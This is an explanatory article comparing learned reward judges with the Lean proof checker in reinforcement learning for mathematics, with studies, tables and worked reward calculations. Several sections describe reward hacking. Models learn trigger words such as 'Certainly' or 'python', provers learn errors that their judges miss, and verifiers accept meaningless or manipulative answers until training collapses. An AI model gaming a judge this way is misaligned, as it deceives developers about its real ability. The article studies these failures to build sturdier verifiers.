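# Where learned reward judges and formal proof checkers disagree on mathematical reasoning

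## How a learned judge and a proof checker reach a verdict

Developers use two kinds of automatic judge to train and grade AI systems that do mathematics. A learned judge is a neural model that reads an answer or an argument and gives it a score. A formal checker is a program that reads proofs in a formal language and accepts one only if every step follows from the axioms by fixed rules. Learned judges can read ordinary mathematical prose on any topic, but they make mistakes. Formal checkers very rarely accept an invalid proof, but they read only formal code, so a person or an AI system has to translate the question into that code first.

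A learned judge and a proof checker sometimes give opposite verdicts on the same piece of mathematics. These disagreements matter outside mathematics because most other fields have no formal checker. In those fields, a learned judge's verdict on whether an AI system did good work may be final, and the judge's errors are much harder to find.

### Training on a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, a judge gives each attempt a number called the reward, and the training algorithm changes the model so that highly rewarded attempts become more likely. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, set out one round of a widely used method, group relative policy optimization, in four steps:

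1. Draw a group of attempts at the same problem.
2. Have the judge score each one.
3. Subtract the group's average score from each score and divide by the group's standard deviation. The result is the attempt's "advantage".
4. Adjust the model's parameters so that attempts with a positive advantage become likelier and the others less likely.

The judge's score is the only information about quality that this procedure uses. If the judge gives a wrong argument a 1, the algorithm reinforces it as strongly as a correct one. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model increases its reward without doing the intended task better.

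### The judges

The simplest judge is a rule-based verifier. It extracts the final answer from an attempt and compares it with a reference answer by fixed rules, without checking the reasoning. It takes little compute and is hard to fool with persuasive wording, though a crude one may reject "0.5" where the reference is "1/2".

Comparing final answers is a limited test of reasoning because people and models can often guess an answer. In *Proof-RM*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this with IneqMath, a set of problems that replaces proofs of inequalities with short-answer questions. An undergraduate with modest competition experience got 84% right under a one-minute limit, mainly by plugging in special values and without constructing a full proof. Many harder problems also have no short answer to compare. For example, four of the six problems in the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad asked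 only for a proof.

The learned judges that fill this gap include outcome and process reward models. An outcome reward model, as *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) defines it, takes a problem and a complete solution and returns one score. A process reward model scores each step separately. According to the textbook chapter in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a single outcome score is easy to collect but does not show which step went wrong, while step scores give more feedback but are harder to collect and easier to hack if badly specified. People can label the steps, or a formal checker can, as in the LeanPRM project.

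A third form of learned judge is a general-purpose language model that grades from a marking scheme without special training. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) uses Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted with the problem, the candidate's solution, a reference solution and grading guidelines. The grader's developers considered it a reasonable proxy for experts but used human marks for all their main results.

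In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) developed a learned grader using expert marks from 0 to 7 on 435 model-written solutions to 145 competition problems. When the grader chose the best of 16 proofs for each problem, its choices averaged 4.14 points, well above the 2.48 for a simple right-or-wrong grader but somewhat below the 4.62 for a human choosing from the same proofs.

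A learned judge also inherits the errors in its training labels. Yang and colleagues needed about 21,000 labelled proofs, too many for experts to mark, so they relied largely on language models for the labels. They kept only proofs on which five readings by three models all agreed. They then had people check samples and dropped every category of proof in which people and models agreed too rarely. The final threshold was 90% agreement, which still allows a fair number of wrong labels.

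### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language in which people and AI systems write theorems and proofs, and it is also the software that checks them. Here is a complete Lean theorem:

```
theorem two_add_two : 2 + 2 = 4 := by
  rfl
```

The statement is between the first colon and the `:=`, and the proof is whatever follows `by`. Here the proof is one command, `rfl`, short for reflexivity, which proves that a thing equals itself. Overreacted's *The Math Is Haunted* (2025), an introduction for programmers, explains that Lean unfolds the definitions of 2, 4 and + until both sides become the same expression, which is zero with the "next number" operation applied four times. If the 4 were a 5, the two sides would not match and Lean would report an error.

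Longer proofs use many such commands. Lean converts them into a fully explicit proof and passes it to the kernel for the final check. *Type Checking in Lean 4* describes the kernel as a program with only the machinery needed to build and check expressions in Lean's logic. The commands, or the AI system that chose them, need not be trustworthy, because the kernel should reject any bad proof they produce.

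Most theorems also use Mathlib, Lean's main library of human-reviewed mathematics. It holds nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026). A proof can cite any of these theorems instead of proving it again. The definitions matter just as much, since the meaning of a theorem about prime numbers depends on how the code defines "prime".

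Two easy ways to get a theorem past Lean without proving it are to use the keyword `sorry` and to add an axiom. `sorry` marks a gap to be filled later, and it closes any goal, including 2 = 3. An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof. The overreacted tutorial adds the axiom 2 = 3 and then proves 2 + 2 = 6 by using the axiom to replace each 2 with a 3 and closing the resulting goal with `rfl`. Lean raises no error because the conclusion follows from the axiom.

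Unfinished proofs and added axioms are both easy to detect. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom a theorem depends on, including those that enter through other theorems. Lean's reference manual says to expect at most three, the standard axioms of ordinary mathematics in Lean. If `sorryAx` is in the list, part of the proof, or of a theorem it relies on, is missing. Any other unfamiliar name needs an explanation because, as Lean's *Axioms* warns, the software cannot check whether a new axiom is consistent.

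A passing check, with the axioms listed, guarantees that the proof proves the formal statement from those axioms, but not that the statement means what its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, writes Fermat's Last Theorem as the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3. Lean compiles this statement, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Nobody can prove the statement as written, but a proof of its negation takes only a line or two, and Lean would be right to accept it. A careless reader could mistake that proof for a refutation of Fermat's Last Theorem.

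Researchers call the missing property faithfulness, which means that the formal statement has the same meaning as the original. The issue has become pressing with autoformalization, in which AI systems translate ordinary mathematics into formal code, often producing more than anyone reads in full. Lean's manual puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as malicious ones and recommends checking them with a tool called comparator. A trusted person writes the statement in a separate file, and comparator confirms that the submitted proof proves exactly that statement, definitions included, and uses only permitted axioms. In its strictest mode, it also runs several independently written kernels. The manual lists what the user must still trust, including that Lean's logic is sound, that comparator works correctly, and that the trusted statement contains no human error.

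### Five ways the verdicts can part

- The learned judge accepts a wrong argument. This is a false acceptance, and for many judges it is common. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, survey 58 studies of judges' errors. In one of them, a language model that graded answers to a standard set of competition problems accepted 33.6% of the wrong ones. In another, researchers got language-model judges to approve a response that consisted of a single colon.

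- The checker accepts a valid proof of the wrong statement. The kernel has made no mistake here. The fault lies in the translation, and a learned judge or a human who reads the original question may be the one to catch it.

- The checker's software errs and accepts an invalid proof. This is rare, but AI systems found faults of this kind in Lean's kernel in 2026, and Lean now ships with four additional kernels, according to its creator (de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*).

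- The checker cannot confirm something true. When code fails to compile, this shows only that this code does not prove this statement. The theorem may be true, and the written proof may be perfectly good, while the formal version lacks a step or the library lacks a definition. Xena reports that one recent attempt merely to state the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, needed over 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib.

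- The learned judge rejects a sound argument. Some judges err mostly in this direction. Gupta and Joshi cite a reward model for mathematics that accepted only 2.0% of wrong responses in one test but rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

In training, a false rejection, which withholds a deserved reward, is usually less harmful than a false acceptance, which rewards the model for unwanted output.

### What a 5% error rate does to the reward

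Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts at hard problems and 20 are correct. The judge accepts 95% of correct attempts and 5% of wrong ones.

| | Attempts | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 20 | 19 | 1 |
| Wrong | 980 | 49 | 931 |
| Total | 1,000 | 68 | 932 |

The judge is right about 950 of the 1,000 attempts, but only 19 of the 68 attempts it rewards (28%) are correct. This happens because only 20 of the 1,000 attempts are correct. The judge rewards 19 of those, but it also rewards 5% of the 980 incorrect attempts, which is 49. On harder problems, correct attempts are rarer, so an even smaller share of the rewarded attempts is correct.

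Training can still work when the judge makes random errors. Rad and colleagues show that the result then depends on the difference between the share of correct attempts the judge accepts and the share of wrong ones it accepts, which here is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. In their model, learning goes in the right direction whenever this difference is above zero, and errors only slow it down.

If we treat the 1,000 attempts above as one group, the average score is 0.068 and the standard deviation is about 0.25, so each accepted attempt has an advantage of about +3.7 and each rejected one about −0.27. Correct attempts are nearly always accepted and average +3.5, while wrong attempts are accepted one time in twenty and average −0.07. The judge rejects any particular mistake most of the time, so the model gradually stops making it. Once half of the attempts are correct, 95% of the rewarded ones are correct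 too.

The result depends on the judge's errors being random. Suppose the 49 wrongly accepted attempts all open with the same stock phrase, and the judge accepts anything that opens that way. An attempt with the phrase gets +3.7 every time, slightly more than the +3.5 that a correct attempt gets on average. The phrase is also far easier to learn than mathematics. Say that training spreads it to 490 of the 980 wrong attempts, while the correct ones stay as they were. The judge then accepts 509 attempts, of which 19 are correct, or under 4%. The average reward has risen more than sevenfold, but the model has learned no mathematics. If the phrase reaches all 980, the judge accepts wrong attempts more often than correct ones. The difference between the two rates falls below zero, and the model of Rad and colleagues then predicts that training will drive correct attempts out.

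Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) produced this effect on purpose in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained small language models on sums with decimals, using an exact judge with planted errors. In one run the judge accepted any output that contained the word "Certainly". The model learned to begin with that word and still reasoned mostly correctly. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, it stopped improving at 64.3% accuracy because nearly everything it wrote now earned full reward. In another run the word was "python". The model learned to write Python-like code followed by an invented output, and its accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under an accurate judge.

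The two words had different effects because "certainly" tends to appear in ordinary worked solutions, whereas "python" brought in a habit that made correct answers less likely. The judge's initial error rate was a poor predictor of the damage. When Egashira and colleagues had the judge accept near misses on both sides of the true answer, training stalled. Accepting near misses on only one side let through fewer wrong answers but did more harm, apparently because the reward then pushed the model steadily towards answers that were too high or too low. False rejections did much less harm. Even a judge that rejected every answer in English only delayed learning, because one model switched to Chinese.

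These errors were planted in a toy task, and natural errors do not always grow with training. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) tracked training on programming problems whose tests accepted some wrong programs. The share of reward that went to wrong programs did not increase in any of the three model families, and in one it drifted down. Training makes a judge's false acceptances worse when the model can find what triggers them by chance and repeat it. If a learned judge responds to tone or phrasing, the same trigger works on every problem. A misstated Lean theorem can also allow an easy proof nobody intended, but the trick carries over to other problems only if their statements contain the same error.

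## Formal proofs scored by language models and by Lean

When a proof is written in Lean, a learned judge and Lean can check the same text, so translation can't introduce errors. If they disagree about whether the proof is valid, Lean is almost certainly right. Formal proofs therefore give the most reliable count of a learned judge's errors.

The usual reason to have a learned judge score a proof that Lean can check is that Lean only passes or fails a proof, with no credit for partial progress. A proof that fails at its last step gets the same zero as nonsense. If every attempt at a hard problem fails, every score equals the group's average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. A judge that could tell a near miss from a hopeless attempt would help. Lean can also be slow, and a learned judge may be faster.

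### Pairs of valid and broken proofs

Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues (2026), in *FormalRewardBench*, tested learned judges on 250 pairs of Lean proofs. Each pair contains a valid and an invalid proof of the same theorem, and the judge has to prefer the valid one. The theorems come from miniF2F, a standard set of 488 competition problems stated in Lean. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-671B, a model that specialises in writing Lean proofs, supplied the valid proofs. Claude Opus 4.5 helped to make the invalid ones, 50 for each of five kinds of error:

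- **Minimal change:** one name or symbol in a valid proof is different.
- **Misleading comments:** a failed proof comes with comments that explain it as if it were correct.
- **Python:** Python code that computes an answer stands in place of the Lean proof.
- **Typical mistake:** the proof contains an error that models often make, such as citing the wrong theorem.
- **Long and wrong:** the proof is lengthy and looks sophisticated, but fails.

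Outside the Python group, Lean accepted every valid proof and rejected every invalid one. A filter removed proofs with trivial errors, such as a misplaced symbol.

Here is a valid proof adapted from the examples that Ulusan and colleagues give for a minimal change:

```
theorem chain (a b c : ℕ) (h1 : a < b) (h2 : b < c) : a < c :=
  lt_trans h1 h2
```

The assumptions a < b and b < c are named `h1` and `h2`. The library theorem `lt_trans` combines them into a < c, but only in that order, because the right side of the first inequality must match the left side of the second. The broken version ends in `lt_trans h2 h1`, which puts b < c before a < b. Lean rejects the proof because c and a do not match.

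A reader can easily miss the swap because both assumptions are true, the proof needs both, and the conclusion follows from them. In ordinary prose, "b < c and a < b, so a < c" is a correct argument. A judge that approved the broken version would have accepted valid mathematics but missed the error in the Lean code.

Judges can also reject Lean code that compiles. *MathAdv* (2026) tested four models on short Lean theorems that look like nonsense but compile. Some rely on the default value that Lean gives to the first element of an empty list. When asked whether the code would compile, GPT-5.5 was right 58% of the time. The DeepSeek models scored as low as 4%, the rate for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, even though it explained the tricks behind the theorems almost perfectly.

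### How well the judges did

Ulusan and colleagues tested 26 models in four groups: leading commercial models, models trained to compare answers, open general-purpose models, and specialised provers. Each model compared the two proofs side by side, once in each order, and got credit only if it chose the valid proof both times. Random guessing would score 25%. The table lists the best model in each group on this test.

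| Best model in group | All pairs | Minimal change | Misleading comments | Python | Typical mistake | Long and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial: Claude Opus 4.5 | 59.8% | 46% | 52% | 72% | 50% | 60% |
| Trained judge: Selene-1-70B | 44.4% | 44% | 44% | 96% | 18% | 20% |
| Open general-purpose: Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 37.6% | 32% | 44% | 94% | 14% | 4% |
| Prover: Goedel-Prover-V2-32B | 24.4% | 8% | 28% | 46% | 18% | 22% |

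(The five figures for Claude Opus 4.5 average 56%, apparently because its overall score leaves out 16 of the 250 pairs.)

The models also scored each proof separately, and a model succeeded if it gave the valid proof the higher score. With this method, the best results for each group, in the same order as the table, were 70.1%, 52.8%, 39.8% and 36.4%.

The trained judges did well mainly where they only had to detect that the code was not Lean. On long, wrong proofs, two of them scored 0% and 2%, far below chance, which suggests that they rated longer proofs higher. Claude Opus 4.5's scores varied less across error types, but it still failed more often than it succeeded on minimal changes.

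The provers' weak results are surprising because these models are trained to write valid Lean proofs. Ulusan and colleagues suggest that provers are trained on correct proofs and so never learn to find errors, but they did not test this. Specialised training may also have left the provers poor at following grading instructions. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B chose the valid proof 94.9% of the time when it came first and 9.8% when it came second, so the model mostly chose whichever proof came first.

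Claude Opus 4.5 ranked first at spotting the invalid proofs, but it may have had an advantage because it wrote or edited them. The newest models in the test date from late 2025, and current ones may do better.

### Judges trained to predict Lean's verdict

None of those models had been trained specifically to predict whether Lean would accept a proof. Milikic, Bamas and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs*, trained judges on 4.84 million Lean programs labelled with Lean's verdicts, aiming to evaluate proofs faster. In their training setup, Lean took about 420 seconds to check each batch of 1,024 proofs, which was 40% of the total training time.

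A time limit can also cause Lean to reject valid proofs. Any proof that took more than 60 seconds to check received no reward, and in a sample of 24,576 attempts, 870 ran out of time. When Milikic and colleagues allowed ten minutes, Lean finished checking 797 of these, and 463 of the 797 (58%) were valid.

The main judge consists of two language models. The first gives a yes or no for each proof. If the answer is yes, the second predicts the messages Lean would produce, and the judge accepts the proof only if the predicted messages contain no error. This judge agreed with Lean on 87.8% of 68,932 proofs written by three public provers. A much smaller judge, with 395 million parameters, agreed on only 58.6%.

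Milikic and colleagues then trained a prover with rewards from different sources. In the mixed runs, Lean and a learned judge checked proofs at the same time. When the judge had finished, the prover received Lean's verdict on the proofs Lean had already checked and the judge's prediction on the rest. The table shows the share of miniF2F problems the prover solved after training, with Lean checking the final proofs.

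| Source of reward | Solved in 1 attempt | Solved in 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 53.8% | 72.8% |
| Lean, 60-second limit | 62.4% | 71.3% |
| Lean, 13-second limit | 59.8% | 69.7% |
| Lean and the two-model judge | 62.2% | 72.4% |
| Two-model judge alone | 59.0% | 70.7% |
| Lean and the yes-or-no model | 57.6% | 70.3% |
| Lean and the smallest judge | 48.4% | 63.1% |

Mixing Lean with the best judge gave almost the same result as Lean alone and cut the time per training step by 31%. The same judge without Lean also improved the prover, but by less. The smallest judge made the prover worse than before training, even though about a third of the verdicts still came from Lean.

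The judges also accepted a larger share of invalid proofs as the prover trained against them. Between steps 25 and 250, that share rose from 17.8% to 28.9% for the two-model judge, from 37.0% to 74.1% for the yes-or-no model, and from 87.6% to 99.6% for the smallest judge. The prover appears to have learned to make errors that the judges miss. These errors arose naturally, whereas Egashira and colleagues planted theirs.

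These judges predict Lean's pass-or-fail result, so they save time but give no credit for partial progress. Testing the case for partial credit requires a score that can be high even when Lean rejects the proof.

### A critic and Lean as guides in a search

Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, used such a score to guide a search for proofs. Their method is a form of Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible plans and spends more effort on the branches that have scored well. Each round has four stages:

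1. Starting from the theorem, the program follows the most promising branch of the tree to its end.
2. A language model proposes four possible next steps in plain English, such as "split into even and odd cases".
3. A critic model rates each step from 0 to 100, and a prover writes complete Lean proofs based on each plan.
4. The program adds the critic's rating, divided by 100, to the share of those proofs that Lean accepts. It then uses this score to update the averages along the branch.

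For example, if the critic gives a step 70 and Lean accepts one of its two proofs, the step scores 0.70 + 0.50 = 1.20. To choose a branch, the program compares

Q + √2 × √(ln P / N),

where Q is the step's average score so far, N is the number of times the search has visited it, and P is the number of visits to the step before it. The square-root term favours steps that the search has rarely tried. Four rounds, with four new steps per round and two proofs per step, make 32 attempts per problem.

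Vamshi and Yang compared the full score with the critic's rating alone. They also ran the provers without any search, simply asking for 32 proofs. A problem counts as solved if Lean accepts at least one proof. (An audit found invalid proofs that had compiled on another benchmark, but none in these miniF2F results.)

| miniF2F problems solved in 32 attempts | DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | Goedel-Prover-V2-8B |
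|---|---|---|
| No search | 75.2% | 82.4% |
| Search with critic alone | 73.7% | 81.6% |
| Search with critic and Lean | 77.1% | 84.2% |

With the critic alone, the search did no better than asking for 32 separate proofs. Adding Lean's verdicts raised the results by 3.4 and 2.6 percentage points, or by 5.1 and 3.1 points with 64 attempts. Lean therefore appears to be a better guide than the critic.

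However, this gap is hard to explain from the method as described. Every proof in the search is an attempt at the whole theorem, so the problem is solved as soon as Lean accepts one. Until then, Lean's part of the score is zero for every step, so the search should make the same choices as with the critic alone. Vamshi and Yang do not say what else differed between the two versions, so the gap is weak evidence that Lean steered the search better. They also did not test a search guided by Lean alone.

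On an unsolved problem, a pass-or-fail result gives the search no information, so it can't detect partial progress. The choice of critic does seem to matter. When Goedel-Prover wrote both the plans and the proofs, the full method solved 84.2% of problems with Goedel-Prover as critic, 86.1% with DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B and 82.7% with Kimina. A good critic helped, but with Kimina the method did about as well as it would have without search.

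DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, the best critic here, scored only 9.4% in FormalRewardBench's side-by-side test. Rating a plan in English is a different task from spotting an error in Lean code, and success at one may be a poor predictor of success at the other.

### Step rewards from Lean itself

A learned judge is not the only way to get more than pass or fail. When a proof fails, Lean reports which of the proof's commands, called tactics, caused errors. Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, turned these reports into a reward for each tactic. (The LeanPRM project labels steps in ordinary-language proofs instead.)

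If Lean accepts the proof, every tactic gets 1. If the proof fails, tactics before the first error get −0.05, and the tactic with the first error and all later ones get −0.10. The later tactics get −0.10 even where Lean reports no further error, because they build on a broken step. Kim and Yun call this first-error propagation.

The method takes each tactic's reward, subtracts the share of attempts in the group that passed, and adds the result to the ordinary pass/fail advantage at the tactic's first token only (a token is a word or part of a word). The first token is usually the tactic's name, such as `intro` or `apply`, so the extra reward applies to the choice of what to do next. This first-token credit worked better than spreading the reward over the whole tactic or placing it on the last token.

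Suppose one of four attempts passes. The pass/fail advantage is about +1.73 for the successful proof and −0.58 for each failed one. The tactic reward adds 1 − 0.25 = +0.75 at the start of each tactic in the successful proof. In a failed proof, it adds −0.05 − 0.25 = −0.30 before the first error and −0.10 − 0.25 = −0.35 from the first error onward. The totals are +2.48 in the successful proof, and −0.88 before the first error and −0.93 from it onward in a failed proof.

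A sound step in a failed proof therefore earns no positive credit. The method penalises it slightly less than a broken step, but more than pass/fail training alone would. The method differs most from pass/fail training when all four attempts fail. The pass/fail advantages are then all zero, but the tactic rewards of −0.05 and −0.10 still give the model some information about where its proofs went wrong.

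The table shows results for STP-Lean, a prover with 7 billion parameters, on miniF2F and on ProofNet, a set of undergraduate problems. The table's last row comes from a run in which every tactic in a failed proof got the same value, −0.10.

| Training of STP-Lean | miniF2F, 32 attempts | miniF2F, 64 attempts | ProofNet, 32 attempts | ProofNet, 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9% | 56.7% | 17.2% | 19.1% |
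| Pass/fail only | 55.7% | 57.9% | 17.4% | 19.0% |
| Pass/fail and tactic rewards | 57.1% | 59.2% | 18.6% | 19.0% |
| Same, with equal penalties | 57.7% | 58.7% | 17.6% | 18.1% |

Adding tactic rewards to pass/fail training raised scores by 0 to 1.4 points. With another prover, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, the gains were 0.4 to 1.0 points. These gains are fairly consistent but small relative to the variation between repeated evaluations of the same model, which was often half a point or more.

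The run with equal penalties directly tests partial credit, because it does not distinguish sound steps from broken ones. On miniF2F it did about as well as the full method, so most of the gain there must come from something else, perhaps the extra weight on the first token of each tactic. On ProofNet it scored about one point lower, which is some evidence that the distinction helps.

Lean's reports also measure progress poorly. In one failed proof that Kim and Yun examine, the task was to find every function f on the integers with f(2a) + 2f(b) = f(f(a + b)) for all a and b. The model substituted nine pairs of small numbers and then called `omega`, a tactic for linear arithmetic that cannot handle an unknown function. Lean reported an error only at `omega`, so the substitutions, which were all valid, got the milder penalty even though they had brought the proof no closer to a solution.

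Recognising a dead end like this takes judgement about strategy, which a learned judge might be able to supply. *Compiler-Guided Adaptive Proof Search with Cross-Model Synergy on Context-Dependent Theorem Proving* (2026) relies on a language model for this judgement. The model sees two proofs that failed in Lean, along with their errors, and picks the better one to repair. Kim and Yun did not compare their rewards with a learned judge of steps, because they knew of no suitable training data for Lean. FormalRewardBench does not measure this ability either, because every pair includes a valid proof that Lean could have identified without a learned judge.

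## Rule-based and learned answer checkers in reinforcement learning

In most reinforcement learning on mathematics, a verifier compares each final answer with a reference answer, without using formal proofs. This comparison is harder than it sounds because two equal answers can look quite different.

### Correct answers in an unexpected form

A rule-based verifier compares the model's answer with a reference answer, either as text or with algebra software, and it rejects a correct answer when no rule covers the difference in form. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples. In one, the problem asks for an acute angle, the reference answer is π/4, and the verifier rejects the model's answer of 45°. In the other, the reference answer is the binomial coefficient C(n, 4), and the model gets no reward for the equivalent expression n(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)/24.

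To measure how often this happens, Huang and colleagues sampled model answers to 1,000 problems from each of four mathematical training sets. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged whether each answer matched the reference, and it agreed closely with two human annotators on a sample of 1,000. The table shows how often three common verifiers rejected correct answers from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a strong open model at the time. The last column covers a separate set of general science questions.

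| Verifier | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | General science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verl | 8% | 14% | 11% | 22% | 65% |
| Qwen-Math | 5% | 6% | 6% | 14% | 42% |
| Math-Verify | 5% | 6% | 5% | 12% | 53% |

Verl mainly compares text, while the other two verifiers also interpret mathematical notation. Verl rejected an average of 14% of correct answers across the four mathematical sets, which is the study's headline figure for rule-based verifiers. The other two averaged 7 to 8%. About 99% or more of the mathematical answers that each verifier accepted were correct.

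Stronger models had more of their correct answers rejected, because they solve harder problems with more complicated answers. A verifier's settings also affect how many correct answers it rejects. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four configurations of widely used verifiers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers that were mathematically identical to the reference. In one configuration, spaces and punctuation caused most of the failures.

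### Adding a learned verifier

A learned verifier is a learned judge that decides whether the model's answer matches the reference answer. For the angle problem, a small reasoning model worked out that 45 × π/180 = π/4 and accepted the answer, without anyone having to write a rule for that case in advance.

Small learned verifiers also get easy cases wrong. On DeepScaleR, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B rejected 23% of correct answers when used alone, compared with 6.5% for Math-Verify. Huang and colleagues therefore combined the two:

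1. Math-Verify compares the answers. If it accepts, the attempt gets the reward.
2. If Math-Verify rejects, the learned verifier looks at the answers, and its verdict is final.

This hybrid rejected only 3.2% of correct answers. Of the answers it accepted, 98.6% were correct, slightly below the 99.5% for Math-Verify alone.

A hybrid accepts an answer if either the rule-based checker or the learned verifier accepts it, so it makes every false acceptance that either would make alone. For example, the learned verifier can approve nonsense that Math-Verify rejected.

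### What happened in training

Huang and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on DeepScaleR, a collection of competition problems. They used group relative policy optimization with eight attempts per problem and changed only the verifier between runs. One run used Math-Verify alone, and each of the others combined it with a different learned verifier.

One of these learned verifiers was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B without further training. For another, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on about 20,000 of its own verdicts that agreed with GPT-4o's. A third, general-verifier, was a publicly available model of similar size that other researchers had fine-tuned for the task.

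To check the rewards, Huang and colleagues sampled 1,000 training problems at each checkpoint (a saved version of the model), generated answers, and had GPT-4o judge them. They used the average of GPT-4o's verdicts as a reference reward. If the training reward rises well above this reference, the verifier is probably rewarding wrong answers.

With the fine-tuned verifier, the training reward jumped above the reference reward after about 450 training iterations. The reference reward later fell steeply, and accuracy on test problems collapsed. The model had learned to write responses with no mathematical content, some extremely short and others long and meaningless, and the verifier accepted them. With the other verifiers, the training reward stayed close to the reference reward.

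The table's middle columns come from a fixed test on answers that Math-Verify had rejected. They show the share of correct answers that each learned verifier accepted and the share of its acceptances that were correct. The last column is the average score on six mathematics benchmarks at each run's best checkpoint, so it doesn't reflect the collapse.

| Source of reward | Correct answers recovered | Acceptances that were right | Score after training |
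|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 41.0 |
| Math-Verify alone | – | – | 55.0 |
| Hybrid, untuned model | 49% | 68% | 57.3 |
| Hybrid, fine-tuned model | 62% | 73% | 55.6 |
| Hybrid, general-verifier | 86% | 90% | 57.0 |

Fine-tuning improved the verifier on both measures of the fixed test but made it a worse source of reward. The same happened on two other training sets. On Skywork-OR1, the rewards diverged at about step 400, and the best score was 55.5, compared with 58.7 for Math-Verify alone and 60.6 with general-verifier. On general science questions, they diverged after about 200 steps. The model then scored 35.9% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, down from 36.4% before training. Training with Math-Verify alone raised the score to 41.4%, and training with general-verifier raised it to 45.0%.

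False rejections also lowered scores. The best hybrid beat Math-Verify alone by 2.3 points on DeepScaleR, and the gap did not close with more training. Gupta and Joshi cite a similar result from another study, in which repairing a rule-based verifier's false rejections raised the final score from 51.8 to 54.5. In the toy task of Egashira and colleagues, false rejections mostly delayed learning. With real answers, they seem to lower scores by a few points that further training does not recover, though this is still far less than the damage from a collapse.

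### Why the fixed test gave no warning

The fixed test contained only genuine attempts at problems. Huang and colleagues separately tested whether verifiers would accept meaningless or manipulative answers, pairing 471 problems with 13 kinds of them. Fine-tuning had made the verifier more likely to accept some kinds, and for one its acceptance rate rose from 21.7% to 35.0%.

However, neither the untuned model nor general-verifier led to a collapse, even though the untuned model accepted more than 20% of several kinds and general-verifier accepted up to 28.5% of one kind. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model in training was too weak to find these flaws. Chance may also have contributed. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment that repeated the same training against a learned judge with ten random seeds. Five runs collapsed, so one successful run is weak evidence that a verifier is safe to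 train against.

The most robust verifier in these tests was xVerify-3B, which gives its verdict without writing out its reasoning. It accepted about 1% or less of each main kind of bad answer. When Huang and colleagues used it in a hybrid, the training reward stayed within 0.004 of the reference. The trained model solved 21.7% of AIME 2024, a competition for strong high-school students, compared with 20.4% for the best hybrid in the table. They think that manipulative text can steer a verifier's written reasoning, and that training on yes-or-no verdicts teaches a model to ignore irrelevant text. But xVerify-3B is also twice the size of the fine-tuned verifier and learned from different data, so the experiment does not show which difference made it more robust.

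xVerify-3B also did well on the fixed test, recovering 78% of the correct answers. A verifier can be both accurate and robust, but its accuracy on ordinary answers does not show whether it is robust.

### Answers that are mathematical objects

General-verifier worked well on DeepScaleR, where most answers are short, but failed badly in a study of more complicated answers. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) built the Principia Collection, a set of 248,748 synthetic problems whose answers are equations, inequalities, intervals, sets, matrices or piecewise functions. Such answers have many equivalent forms, and Math-Verify can miss even trivial equivalences. For example, it failed to match −4ni with −4in.

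Aggarwal and colleagues collected 200 answers on which Math-Verify disagreed with o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. Only Math-Verify had accepted half of them, and only o3 had accepted the other half. They kept the 168 cases on which two human annotators agreed, and the annotators sided with o3 in 158 of them and with Math-Verify in 10. The published precision and recall imply that Math-Verify had accepted 93 of the 168 answers, 88 of them wrongly, and had rejected 70 correct ones. The sample contains only disagreements, so it does not give an overall error rate, but it does show that rule-based verifiers can accept wrong answers when answers are complicated.

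On the same 168 cases, general-verifier agreed with the annotators 82.7% of the time. GPT-OSS-120B, a general-purpose open model from OpenAI, agreed 95.2% of the time with only a prompt. Aggarwal and colleagues then used all three verifiers to train Qwen3-4B-Base. The table shows its average score across several mathematics and science benchmarks.

| Verifier | Trained on DeepScaleR | Trained on the Principia Collection |
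|---|---|---|
| Before training | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| Math-Verify | 28.7 | 16.3 |
| General-verifier | 29.9 | 9.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 30.5 | 31.8 |

The choice of verifier made little difference on DeepScaleR. On the Principia Collection, only GPT-OSS-120B produced a large gain. Training with general-verifier left the model worse than before, even though general-verifier had judged the disputed cases far better than Math-Verify. The scores alone do not show whether the model learned to exploit general-verifier, as in the collapse Huang and colleagues observed, or whether the verifier simply gave too many wrong verdicts.

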